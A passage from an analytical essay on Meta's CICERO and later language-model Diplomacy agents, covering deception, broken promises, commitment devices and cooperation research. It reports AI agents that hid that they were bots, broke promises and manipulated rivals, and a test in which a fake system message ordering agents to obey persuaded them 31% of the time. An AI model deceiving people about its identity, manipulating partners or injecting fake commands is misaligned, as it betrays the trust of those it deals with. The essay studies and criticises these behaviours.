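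The policy is in tension with the researchers' own advice. In the same document, they warn that an AI agent could learn to nudge people toward its objectives, and they give defrauding someone of money as an example. The safeguards they mention include requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings, for which they cite a California law. A board game is neither commercial nor political, so they broke no rule of their own. But the league still shows why such rules matter, since only one player across 40 games is known to have suspected that a program was playing.

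### Whether lying counts in a game of lies

The obvious defense of CICERO is that lying is part of Diplomacy. Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page lists among the basics that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". Everyone who joins a game accepts this, as poker players accept bluffing, so a false promise of support wrongs no one. The people in CICERO's games broke promises too. On this view, the attack on England through the North Sea was good play, and it is a mistake to call it a warning sign, because a deceptive move in a game is not a vice.

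Diplomacy's rules permit lying, which is a convincing defense of CICERO's conduct on the board. That defense does not cover the girlfriend or the players' belief that they were facing a person, because those lies were about who was playing the game. It also does not support Meta's claim that CICERO won while being largely honest. Meta presented this as an achievement because the game rewards dishonesty, so the claim has to meet a higher standard than what the rules allow.

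Meta's better defense is Lewis's claim that CICERO changed its mind and did not lie. Changing one's mind is usually innocent. A friend who promises to help you move house and then has to go to a hospital has not deceived you. But we excuse him because something important happened and because we expect a phone call. CICERO was more like a friend who means each promise when he makes it, but reconsiders after every conversation with anyone, drops the promise for a slightly better offer and never calls. Few people would call him honest, and after a while they would doubt that he had intentions in the ordinary sense, since an intention is supposed to survive the next conversation.

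Diplomacy negotiations last a few minutes, offers arrive from all sides, and human players also revise their plans until the deadline without telling everyone they have disappointed. In this respect CICERO is an ordinary player. But Lewis's distinction is of little value to CICERO's allies, because a program that means every promise can do them the same harm as one that means none, and a player in England's position often cannot tell the two apart.

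Describing the behavior too kindly is also risky. If developers regard every deception by an AI system as equally shameful, they have a reason to call it something else, even where it is harmless. The euphemism hurts no one in a board game, but as a habit it would be dangerous, because the same description could cover a system that drops its commitments where people's money or safety depends on them. Meta could have reported CICERO's broken promises as normal play, with a count, without weakening its result. Lewis did say openly that CICERO changed its mind, and Meta released the records that its critics used. In the CICERO paper, however, Bakhtin and colleagues come closest to explaining how the agent might break a promise when they mention, in the passage on planning, giving it "more leeway to deviate" from the usual human move.

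## Whether CICERO solved trust and commitment between players

When CICERO made England a promise, England could not tell whether CICERO would keep it. Social scientists call this a commitment problem. Dafoe and colleagues define it as the inability to make credible threats or promises, and they distinguish it from problems that better understanding or more communication can solve. Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. One line of scholarship they cite holds that cooperation between rational agents fails only when they lack information or cannot make commitments.

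A Diplomacy program can address the problem of trust by judging which of other people's promises to believe and by giving them reasons to believe its own. CICERO judged others' promises fairly well but did very little to make itself believable.

| Part of the problem | What it means in Diplomacy | What CICERO did |
|---|---|---|
| Judging promises | Germany works out whether Austria will really give its support | Partly answered it, one turn at a time |
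| Credible promises | Austria gives Germany a reason to believe it | Left it open |
| Conditional commitments | Austria binds itself to help if, and only if, Germany does something in return | Avoided it |
| Reputation | Germany knows how Austria treated its earlier partners | Avoided it, because the league hid players' names |
| Binding devices | A contract or mediator holds Austria to its word | Left it open, as the game has none |

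### How CICERO judged other people's promises

Bakhtin and colleagues relied on CICERO's planner, piKL, rather than a lie detector. The planner weighed what people usually do after a similar conversation against what the speaker would gain by doing something else.

In the English Channel example, CICERO responded differently to each of England's three possible replies. It attacked if England refused the truce, and withdrew its fleet but not its armies if England demanded too much. Even when England agreed, CICERO estimated a 15% chance that England would stay in the Channel. Because all orders are simultaneous, CICERO could not wait for England to go first, so it accepted that risk and took its fleet back to the North Atlantic.

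In the planner's formula, such trust depends on temptation. Suppose that, after a friendly reply, the anchor policy gives a 95% chance that England will leave. The table averages the formula's prediction over the six values of λ that CICERO used, with fixed scores and no adjustment for uncertain positions.

| What England would gain by staying | Predicted chance that England leaves |
|---|---|
| It would lose 1% of the game's points | 97% |
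| Nothing | 95% |
| 1% of the points | 69% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 6% | 44% |

The same promise from England is much less credible when England would gain by breaking it. Judging promises this way is a sensible response to cheap talk, and it protected CICERO from the trick that fooled the imitation model, which believed in agreements that had never happened. CICERO assumed that other people reasoned in the same way, so when its planner estimated the effect of its own messages, it discounted promises that were too good to be true, as the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explain.

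CICERO's planner gave every opponent the same mixture of λ values on every turn, covering types of player from the most habit-bound to the most opportunistic. The researchers describe no step that changed this mixture after a betrayal. If England broke its word for a gain of 1%, and CICERO then used Bayes' rule to update its view of England's type, the predicted chance that England would keep the next promise of the same kind would fall from 69% to 28%.

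CICERO did have a weaker form of memory. The model behind its anchor policy read earlier messages and recent orders, and because people grow wary after a betrayal, it probably learned some of that wariness. But the model was imitating how a typical person reacts, and the planner did not reason about whether a particular neighbor was reliable. CICERO's makers said it did not model relationships over a whole game.

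Later work got more out of the same machinery. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used CICERO's value model to look for deceptive proposals, in which one player asks another for certain orders and promises some in return. They calculated three quantities:

- Bait: how much the target would gain by going along if the promise were true.
- Switch: how much worse off the target would be if it went along and the proposer did something else.
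- Edge: how much the proposer would gain from the target's going along while the proposer followed a different plan.

In one illustration, France believes Italy will send its army from Tyrolia to Munich. Italy does not move it there, and France loses Burgundy and later Marseilles to Germany.

The researchers fed these numbers and the text of each message to a small classifier, trained on games in which people had labelled their own lies. On 1,000 test messages, 80 of them lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. A general-purpose language model that judged the messages directly flagged almost half of them, and since only 8% were lies, most of those flags must have been wrong. The classifier's 95% doesn't mean that it caught most lies, because a detector can reach that figure by flagging only the most obvious ones. Still, CICERO's value model evidently contained useful evidence of deceit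 that CICERO itself used only indirectly.

Even a perfect lie detector would help only the player receiving a message. Austria may be sincere about Silesia and still lose the deal because Germany has no good reason to believe Austria.

### When a promise is worth keeping

The standard answer to this problem is that people keep promises when they expect to meet again. A small game shows how much that expectation matters. Germany and Austria have promised to support each other, and each can keep the promise or break it. The Diplomacy story is an added illustration, but the payoffs come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get AI agents to cooperate.

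| | Austria keeps | Austria breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany keeps | 2 each | Germany 0, Austria 3 |
| Germany breaks | Germany 3, Austria 0 | 1 each |

A player who keeps the promise loses 1 point, and the partner gains 2. If they play only once, each does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that they will play again, and that each will keep its promises until the other breaks one and will then never cooperate again. A player who always keeps its word can expect

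2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A player who breaks its promise now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. Here δ is the probability that the two players meet again, so they need to be at least as likely to meet again as not.

This calculation takes for granted that the injured player knows whom it is dealing with. Suppose that in each later round the partner recognizes the traitor only with probability *r*, and otherwise trusts it again and loses again. The traitor's later rounds are then worth 1 with probability *r* and 3 with probability 1 − *r*, and the condition becomes

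δ × *r* ≥ 1/2

| Chance of meeting again (δ) | Chance of recognition (*r*) | Total from keeping | Total from breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

If nobody can recognize a traitor, breaking promises pays at every value of δ.

CICERO's league came close to the last row. Its 40 games had 240 seats for opponents, and 82 people filled them, so the average opponent played CICERO about three times. But the league hid usernames, so players could not recognize CICERO from one game to the next. Someone it had betrayed could play it again without knowing it, and an ally it had treated well had no way to seek it out.

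CICERO could not have used recognition even if the league had allowed it, because it carried nothing from one game to the next.

Within a single game, the players did know who had done what. An Austria that betrayed Germany in 1902 would have an angry neighbor for years. A feature of the rules and a feature of CICERO's design weakened this restraint on CICERO.

Players knew that league games ended after 1908. In the small game, if both players know which round is last, neither has any reason to keep a promise in it. Keeping a promise in the round before then can't secure future cooperation, so neither has a reason to keep one then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players rarely reason that far, and Diplomacy's stakes change from turn to turn, but the temptation to betray grows as the end approaches.

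CICERO's design had a weakness in its value model, which did not take messages as input and so could not distinguish a broken promise from an ordinary attack. CICERO therefore estimated nearly the same future value whether it had kept its word or not. In the small game, if that future value is *V* either way, keeping a promise gives 2 + *V* and breaking it gives 3 + *V*, so breaking it scores 1 higher whatever *V* is.

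Repeated play with the same partner also matters for newer AI systems. Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. The models consistently defected in single games. They cooperated more when they played the same partner repeatedly, but that cooperation fell drastically when partners varied.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of commitment in Diplomacy, came out in December 2022, the same month as CICERO's paper in *Science*. Three of the DeepMind study's eight authors, Yoram Bachrach, Thore Graepel and Kevin McKee, had also helped to write the 2020 agenda. The researchers took programs that already played the no-press game well and let them make contracts instead of negotiating in English. Each contract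 limited the orders that two players could give on the next turn.

The researchers tried two systems. In the first, agents could agree only to peace, meaning that neither side would move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold the other's supply centers, or help anyone else do so. A contract took effect if both sides proposed it. In the second, each agent could offer every other agent one contract that fixed all the orders of both sides. Each agent then chose one contract from those it had made or received, and two agents had a deal if they chose the same one.

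The agents picked offers by simulating the next turn under different contracts and looking for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, favors deals that are good for both sides. The earlier example, in which England and France can take Holland from Germany together, shows how this rule differs from CICERO's method. The gains below are in percentage points of the final score, whereas Kramár and colleagues used chances of winning.

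| Deal | France's gain | England's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| England takes Holland with French support | 0.745 | 6.22 | 4.6 |
| France takes Holland with English support | 7.70 | 0.137 | 1.1 |

The bargaining rule selects the deal in which England takes Holland. CICERO, playing France, would instead have asked England to support a French attack if that support was plausible enough to pass its cutoff, because it chose the plausible move that was best for itself.

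Agents that could negotiate had a large advantage when contracts were binding. In games that mixed negotiating and silent agents, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when contracts fixed every order, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. One kind of breaker played as if it had made no agreements. A cleverer kind, the Conditional Deviator, assumed its partner would keep the agreement, looked for its own best response, and broke the contract whenever it expected to gain. Against agents that always kept their agreements, breakers won up to almost three times as often.

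CICERO chose its final orders much as the Conditional Deviator does, by looking for the order with the highest expected score after a deal. But CICERO also gave a small weight to what people usually do, and it predicted what its partner would do instead of assuming that the partner would be faithful. It still usually kept its promises about specific moves, partly because it had based them on moves it already wanted to make.

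Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. Some agents refused all further deals with anyone who had broken a contract with them, which reduced the breakers' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others, the Sanctioning Agents, retaliated. After a betrayal they chose moves by

own chance of winning − α × the traitor's chance of winning

with α set to 1, so that damaging the traitor counted as much as helping themselves. They kept this up for the rest of the game. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did. The defense cost nothing among faithful agents, because nobody there triggered it.

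The researchers also built a smarter traitor, the Learned Deviator, which chose when to betray its partners. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was high enough and the danger of revenge was low enough. The danger was low if its partners were weak, or if one partner was so dominant that it already had every reason to attack. From then on, the Learned Deviator behaved like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many settings of these two thresholds, each over more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents.

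| Best result for the Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts that fix every order |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Punishment for breaking agreements led an agent that was not designed to be honest to keep nearly all of them. A late, well-timed betrayal was still profitable, however, and Kramár and colleagues note that human players follow a similar strategy.

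The researchers call this honest arrangement only a near-equilibrium. Retaliation hurts the agent that carries it out, so Sanctioning Agents that went on learning might stop punishing or begin to break contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that playing several games in a row against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate, a condition that CICERO's league removed.

CICERO was not designed to punish betrayal. Its planner maximized CICERO's own score and gave no weight to lowering a traitor's, so it would retaliate if doing so raised its own score or if people usually retaliated in that position. A game among seven CICEROs would therefore lack the deterrent that kept the Learned Deviator to its agreements.

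The DeepMind results do not transfer easily to games with people, however. A contract was an exact list of permitted orders, so the other agent could be certain of a breach as soon as it saw the moves. Promises in English are vaguer, and when Wongkamjan's group built software to find broken ones, only about half the cases it flagged were real. An agent that punished on such evidence would often attack a faithful ally. Kramár and colleagues also tested only programs, whose policies stayed fixed, whereas a person might respond to punishment by holding a grudge.

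### Lies to a partner that holds no grudges

People who know they are playing against CICERO seem to conclude that it doesn't punish dishonesty, and they are largely right. In the 2024 games, they lied to it two to three times as often per message as they lied to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to strategy toward a partner that holds no grudges. Repeated-game theory predicts this, because players have no reason to be honest with a partner that never punishes them.

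The counts alone don't establish why people lied more to CICERO. Some people may feel less guilty about lying to a program. CICERO also won most of the games, so it was often the rival most worth misleading. The extra lies did not show up as extra broken promises about moves, which the software detected slightly less often in people's messages to CICERO than in their messages to one another. Players could label anything deceptive as a lie, including claims about third parties and evasions about alliances, so they may have misled CICERO mainly in those ways.

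Lying to CICERO probably gained human players little. Their suggestions changed its plans less than half as often as they changed other people's. CICERO protected itself from liars by relying very little on what anyone told it. This worked, but it did not solve the trust problem, because an honest ally with a good plan met the same resistance.

### Contracts, mediators and moves that bind

Dafoe and colleagues describe commitment devices as ways for agents to bind themselves. A soft device changes the rewards, as a penalty clause does, while a hard one removes an option, as when an invading general burns the boats so the army can't retreat. An agent can use some devices alone, but others need everyone's consent. The most useful promises are conditional, because if one player promises unconditionally to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other still does better by defecting.

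Such devices can work in the small game even if it is played only once. Suppose Germany and Austria sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who breaks the promise pays the other 2. If Austria keeps its promise, Germany gets 2 for keeping its own and 3 − 2 = 1 for breaking it. If Austria breaks its promise, Germany gets 0 + 2 = 2 for keeping its own and 1 for breaking it, since the two payments cancel out. Germany should keep its promise in either case, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

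A mediator can do this without payments. Each player may let the mediator decide for it. The mediator announces beforehand that it will keep the promise for both players if both sign up, and break it for a player who signs up alone. If Austria has signed up, Germany gets 2 by joining and 1 by breaking the promise on its own. If Austria has not signed up and breaks its promise, Germany gets 1 whether it joins or breaks its own promise. A player who signs up therefore doesn't risk being the only one to cooperate. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts and mediation led to the most cooperation between capable language models.

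Diplomacy has no courts or mediators, and players give their orders simultaneously, so Austria can't make its order depend on Germany's. Support orders are the one small exception. Austria's support for a move from Berlin to Silesia takes effect only if Germany makes that move, so Germany can't use it for anything else. But the rules don't let Austria make its support conditional on a favor in return.

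Players get around this by making agreements conditional on things they can see. In one exchange that Wongkamjan and colleagues quote, Turkey proposes an alliance and Italy accepts, "As long as you don't build too many fleets". Everyone can see new fleets on the board, and Turkey needs them to attack Italy by sea. CICERO could write such a sentence because it learned from human messages, but its intents were lists of planned orders and could not include a condition. Its planner would not have checked the fleets to see whether Turkey was keeping the agreement.

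CICERO could use moves that are hard to reverse. When it moved its fleet back to the North Atlantic, it made a surprise attack on England harder the next turn, which was more credible than a promise. The value model could account for the safer position because it was visible on the board. But CICERO chose the move for its expected score, and there is no sign that it planned withdrawals to win trust.

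CICERO's designers could have gone further and bound the program to its promises. The 2020 agenda discusses delegating commitments to machines, and a program can follow a rule more reliably than a person can. CICERO could have refused to give any order that contradicted an explicit promise unless it had first told the other player. The baseline agents in the DeepMind study kept their contracts in roughly this way. To follow such a rule in English, CICERO would have needed a dependable way to recognize its own promises. Opponents who took CICERO for a person also wouldn't have known about the rule, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a credible commitment as one that other actors believe. Even if CICERO had kept every promise, it might not have been able to make a credible one at the start of a game.

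In the same report, Dafoe and colleagues warn that the ability to make commitments is "dual-use", because it also helps with extortion and brinkmanship. They suggest that commitment devices that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favor cooperation more than devices that one party can use alone. For example, with a very large α, the Sanctioning Agent would sacrifice its own chances to make a traitor lose, which would make it very effective at enforcing agreements. But a player that could bind itself in the same way could also threaten to ruin a neighbor who refused to hand over a supply center.

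## How general-purpose language models play Diplomacy

Most later Diplomacy agents have used very little of CICERO's method, which is one sign that others could not easily build on it.

General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, improved quickly after 2022, and researchers began to ask whether such a model could play the whole game itself. In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play by leading it through each turn with a fixed series of questions. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give orders in the no-press game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) introduced software that lets almost any language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training, and tested models that were current in mid-2025.

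| System | Human games | Planner | What guides its messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 125,261 | piKL, on every turn | Planned moves for both players |
| Richelieu | None | None; the language model sets itself sub-goals | The same sub-goals |
| DipLLM | Indirectly, through a model that imitates people | piKL, in training | It sends no messages |
| The software from Duffy and colleagues | None | None | The model's own notes on its goals and relationships |

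### Richelieu

On each turn, Richelieu's language model sorts the other powers into likely allies and enemies and estimates what each of them wants. It then sets a sub-goal, such as containing a power that is growing too fast, and searches its memory for similar positions to see how such goals turned out. Before writing to another player, it must judge, among other things, whether that player is lying and whether it needs to deceive them. It chooses its orders after negotiating.

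Richelieu handles trust more directly than CICERO did. It scores each player's honesty by comparing their statements with the orders they then gave, and uses the score to judge their later statements. CICERO's planner had no such score.

Richelieu's memory comes from self-play, with copies of the agent controlling all seven countries. Self-play left DORA unable to work with players other than copies of itself. But Richelieu starts from a model already trained on human writing, so it doesn't have to invent a language or discover bargaining.

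The researchers tested Richelieu against CICERO in games with negotiation, giving three countries to one agent and four to the other. Richelieu won 6.8% of the time per country when it had four countries and 6.7% when it had three, compared with 6.0% and 6.1% for CICERO. More than half of the games had no outright winner. Including games in which a player finished with the most centers without winning outright, Richelieu came first about 15% of the time per country and CICERO about 13%. Equally strong players would each come first 14.3% of the time. The advantage is small but probably real, since the study typically ran 1,000 games per test.

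The researchers also started with plain GPT-4 and added Richelieu's parts one at a time, testing each version in games with three copies of the agent and four of CICERO.

| Version (each row adds to the one above) | Outright wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Judging other players' intentions and relationships | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| The questions before negotiating | 3.8% | 57.3% |
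| Memory of past positions | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

CICERO and the other copies nearly always eliminated GPT-4 when it played without the added parts. Sub-goals, which make the model plan beyond the current turn, produced the largest gain in wins. The negotiation questions added only half a point, though they did help the model survive. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts, so these figures are only a rough guide. They fit CICERO's own tests, where judging positions well mattered more than writing good messages.

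The choice of language model also affected performance. With the full system and self-play, Llama 3 nearly matched CICERO, while ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, was 1.6 points behind.

### DipLLM

DipLLM, by contrast, kept CICERO's kind of planning. Xu and colleagues had DipNet, an older model that imitates human players, play games against itself. They ran a version of piKL on the positions, with DipNet as the anchor policy, to score the possible orders, then trained a language model to prefer the orders that scored well. The finished agent could choose its orders without the planner, in 10 to 20% of the time CICERO needed.

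A player may control up to 34 units, each with about 26 possible orders, so the number of combinations is enormous. DipLLM therefore chooses orders one unit at a time, adding each to its instructions before choosing the next. Against six copies of DipNet, a version that chose all its orders at once scored 0.8% even after training. A version that chose them one at a time scored 9.9% without the training and 29.4% with it.

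In no-press games among a mixed group of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% on the sum-of-squares measure, compared with 20.8% for CICERO. The researchers ran every agent without search to save time, so CICERO played these games without its planner. When they restored the planner and had one DipLLM play six CICEROs, DipLLM still won more than a seventh of the games. CICERO was also playing without the conversation it was designed for.

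Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of the data that CICERO did. The CICERO paper did not give a figure, so they estimated it from CICERO's use of computing power. DipLLM also benefited from DipNet's earlier training on a large archive of human games. So DipLLM still used CICERO's approach to planning, but with less data.

The study also casts some doubt on Richelieu. Xu and colleagues built a comparison agent that used several of Richelieu's techniques through instructions alone, and it played so badly that they left it out of the main tournament. Guan and colleagues had reported that the full Richelieu beat CICERO and five other agents at the no-press game. Richelieu's memory from self-play may explain the difference, since an agent given only instructions would lack it.

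### Models without special training

The software from Duffy and colleagues turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the legal orders and describes the neighboring territories and the nearest enemies and supply centers. The model also receives its private diary and its rating of every other power, from enemy to ally. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games ended no later than the game year 1925, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves.

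The score adds up the years the model survived, the centers it held and, if it won, how many years early. It can't be compared with the 25.8% that CICERO earned in shorter games against people, playing a randomly assigned country. France is also a favorable country to play.

Larger models generally did better, and the best were OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2. The scores correlated at 0.65 with a public ranking based on people's votes for chatbot answers. The game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, although the software had listed the legal ones for them.

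How a model played depended heavily on its instructions. With plain instructions, the small model Mistral-Small told its units to hold 59% of the time, which wastes most turns. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times, more aggressively each time, eventually telling the model that holding meant a "0% WIN RATE" and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. One change told the models to support their own attacks before their allies' moves, so the better results came partly from giving allies lower priority.

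*To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), an article in Every, the online publication where Duffy launched the project, describes the same effect in a stronger model. Aggressive instructions turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 played strongly without them.

### Strong models that talk and lose ground

Sending messages helped CICERO against imitators, but some general-purpose models have played worse when they could negotiate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play four-agent games of Diplomacy with and without negotiation as part of *SPIN-Bench*, a set of planning and social tests.

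| Model | Centers without negotiation | Centers with negotiation | Share of its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 41% |

Other players agreed with o1 more often than with any other model, but o1's results also suffered the most from talking. Yao and colleagues suggest that too many messages disrupt a model's planning. They also found that models rarely changed their approach after a betrayal.

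Duffy and colleagues suspected another explanation, that o3 was reluctant to take territory from friends. Other players stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army. In full-press games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test without messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points, which would happen by luck about one time in 50. This fits their explanation, but the result would be the same if conversation distracted o3. The reasons o3 wrote down for its moves might help to tell the two apart.

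If o3 does hold back for its friends' sake, it differs from CICERO, which a friendship could hardly restrain.

### Promises

Duffy and colleagues ran eight games with each of four models playing France, and used GPT-4o to find the model's promises and check them against its next orders. On average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The table gives the share broken for each type of promise.

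| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks nearly twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that explains little of the gap between their rates of broken promises. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. The main difference is that Kimi-K2 was far more likely to attack a player it had promised to leave alone.

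The researchers call broken promises betrayals. They see an "emergent understanding of strategic cost" in the models' tendency to keep promises that demand little and break those that would restrict them. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, which these models did very often. To support an ally, a model must give an order that exactly matches the ally's move, and the game often rejected these models' orders. The method counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so it can't distinguish deliberate betrayal from misreading the map.

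The checking was also shaky. When the researchers ran GPT-4o at three settings on 50 messages, the versions agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Because all three were the same model, even perfect agreement would not have shown that their answers were correct.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those for CICERO, which Wongkamjan and colleagues counted per message, or with the available figures for people. Players in the human games of 2020 labelled 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, and Wongkamjan and colleagues classed 286 of those as deception about moves, but neither count includes the number of promises the players made.

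A rough comparison is still possible. The software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, so for CICERO to have broken 35% of its promises about moves, it must have made a promise in only about one of every 46 messages. It suggested moves to other players in about one message in 12, and if it made promises that often too, it broke about one in ten. The two methods count different kinds of promise, and CICERO was playing people, not small language models, but the gap is wide enough that CICERO probably kept its word about the next turn more reliably than these models did.

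CICERO had an advantage here because it chose its move before writing a message, then described that move. The newer agents don't do this. Richelieu sets sub-goals, but they are much looser than a list of orders, and its instructions tell it to consider deception.

Some models have been much more loyal than others. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a page about the project's June 2025 launch with 18 models, describes o3 manipulating its rivals and Claude often choosing "peace over victory". According to Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, a news report on the same games, Claude Opus 4 refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat. These are impressions from a few dozen broadcast games, but one measurement from Duffy and colleagues is consistent with them. Other powers' opinions of a model usually fell steeply as it gained centers, and Claude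 Opus 4 was the exception.

If those differences hold up, a general-purpose model's loyalty may come from habits it learned in training that had nothing to do with Diplomacy, whereas CICERO's depended largely on a number that its designers chose.

### Persuasion

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether the models could persuade other powers. They set up a position in game year 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over using a specified method of persuasion. Mistral-Small played the other six. They ran each method 20 times with each of three models as Turkey, and counted a success whenever a power stopped rating Turkey an enemy.

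Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly ever worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and sincere apologies also did better than argument. The most successful method was a fake system message that ordered the recipient to obey and to answer "Yes, my liege", which worked 31% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive models. GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded without the fake command.

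A similar trick misled Meta's imitation model, and CICERO relied on its planner to resist it. A language model that hasn't been trained for Diplomacy has to detect the trick without that planner. Mistral-Small is a small model, so its failures don't show that the same message would mislead larger ones.

### What outlasted CICERO

CICERO's planner has remained the most useful of its parts. DipLLM used the same method to train a language model. Plain GPT-4 lost almost every game against agents that planned better.

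These systems use nothing like CICERO's intents and filters, which Meta needed because its small language model made so many mistakes. In SPIN-Bench, another language model judged that more than 98% of each model's messages matched the strategy it had stated. That test is looser than the one Meta's experts applied to CICERO, but it suggests that writing messages to fit a plan is no longer the hard part. The rejected orders show that models still had difficulty understanding the board in 2025.

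An agent no longer needs the archive of human games to hold a conversation and finish a game, but researchers still use it to study how people negotiate. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, sorted messages from 4,000 of these games into eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. Players who used these tactics more tended to gain more centers that year, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. The language models they tested used the tactics differently from people. Training the models on 18,420 turns of successful human dialogue reduced the difference, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped the models win.

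There are few results from 2026. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models by trial and error in Duffy and colleagues' software, at a cost of about $30,000. It analyzes two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies coordination among language models in a different conquest game. Nobody seems to have published full-press results for the strongest models of late 2026, which should play much better than o3 did. *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) still presents CICERO as the landmark in the full game and Diplodocus as the landmark in the no-press game.

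There also seem to be no published games between the newer agents and strong human players. When someone on the launch site Product Hunt asked how the models in AI Diplomacy would do against a person, one of the makers replied that they would try to launch that next. Richelieu's small lead over CICERO is weak evidence of how it would do with people, because programs that do well against other programs can do much worse with people, as CICERO did. Language models learn far more about people in training than DORA did, but only games with people can show whether that is enough for a person to want one as an ally.

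## Whether CICERO was cooperation research or capability work

Meta presented CICERO as progress in cooperation between people and AI, while Branwen saw it as capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems generally more capable. Five questions help to tell the two apart in any project.

| Question | Answer that suggests cooperation research | Answer that suggests capability work |
|---|---|---|
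| What did the researchers set out to do? | Help several parties reach a result that is better for all of them | Make a system better at reaching its own goal |
| What did they measure? | How the system's partners fared | How the system fared |
| Who can use the result? | People who have to deal with such systems, as well as their builders | Mainly those who want an advantage over others |
| Does it help cooperation more than manipulation or general ability? | Yes, an honest partner gains more from it than a swindler | No, both gain about equally |
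| What did others build on it? | Tools that help people agree or avoid being cheated | Stronger AI systems |

The fourth question is the hardest. Researchers discuss it as differential progress, which means advancing cooperation faster than the harmful uses of the same skills. In March 2022, eight months before Meta announced CICERO, the Cooperative AI Foundation held a seminar on how to motivate and measure such progress as part of *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. The Foundation also lists whether and how far such selective development is possible as a research topic.

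### What Meta aimed at and what it measured

In its announcement, Meta asked whether researchers could build agents that "negotiate, persuade, and work with people to achieve strategic goals". In the CICERO paper's abstract, the researchers describe the challenge as building agents that "communicate intentionally with humans". Both aims involve people, but neither includes making those people better off. An agent can achieve its strategic goals while either helping its partners or using them. Dafoe and colleagues, by contrast, had defined cooperative AI by joint welfare.

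Meta measured success by CICERO's score and rank, which is hard to avoid in a zero-sum game because the players' combined score is fixed. CICERO's opponents averaged less than an equal share of the points, but a strong human player would have lowered their scores as much.

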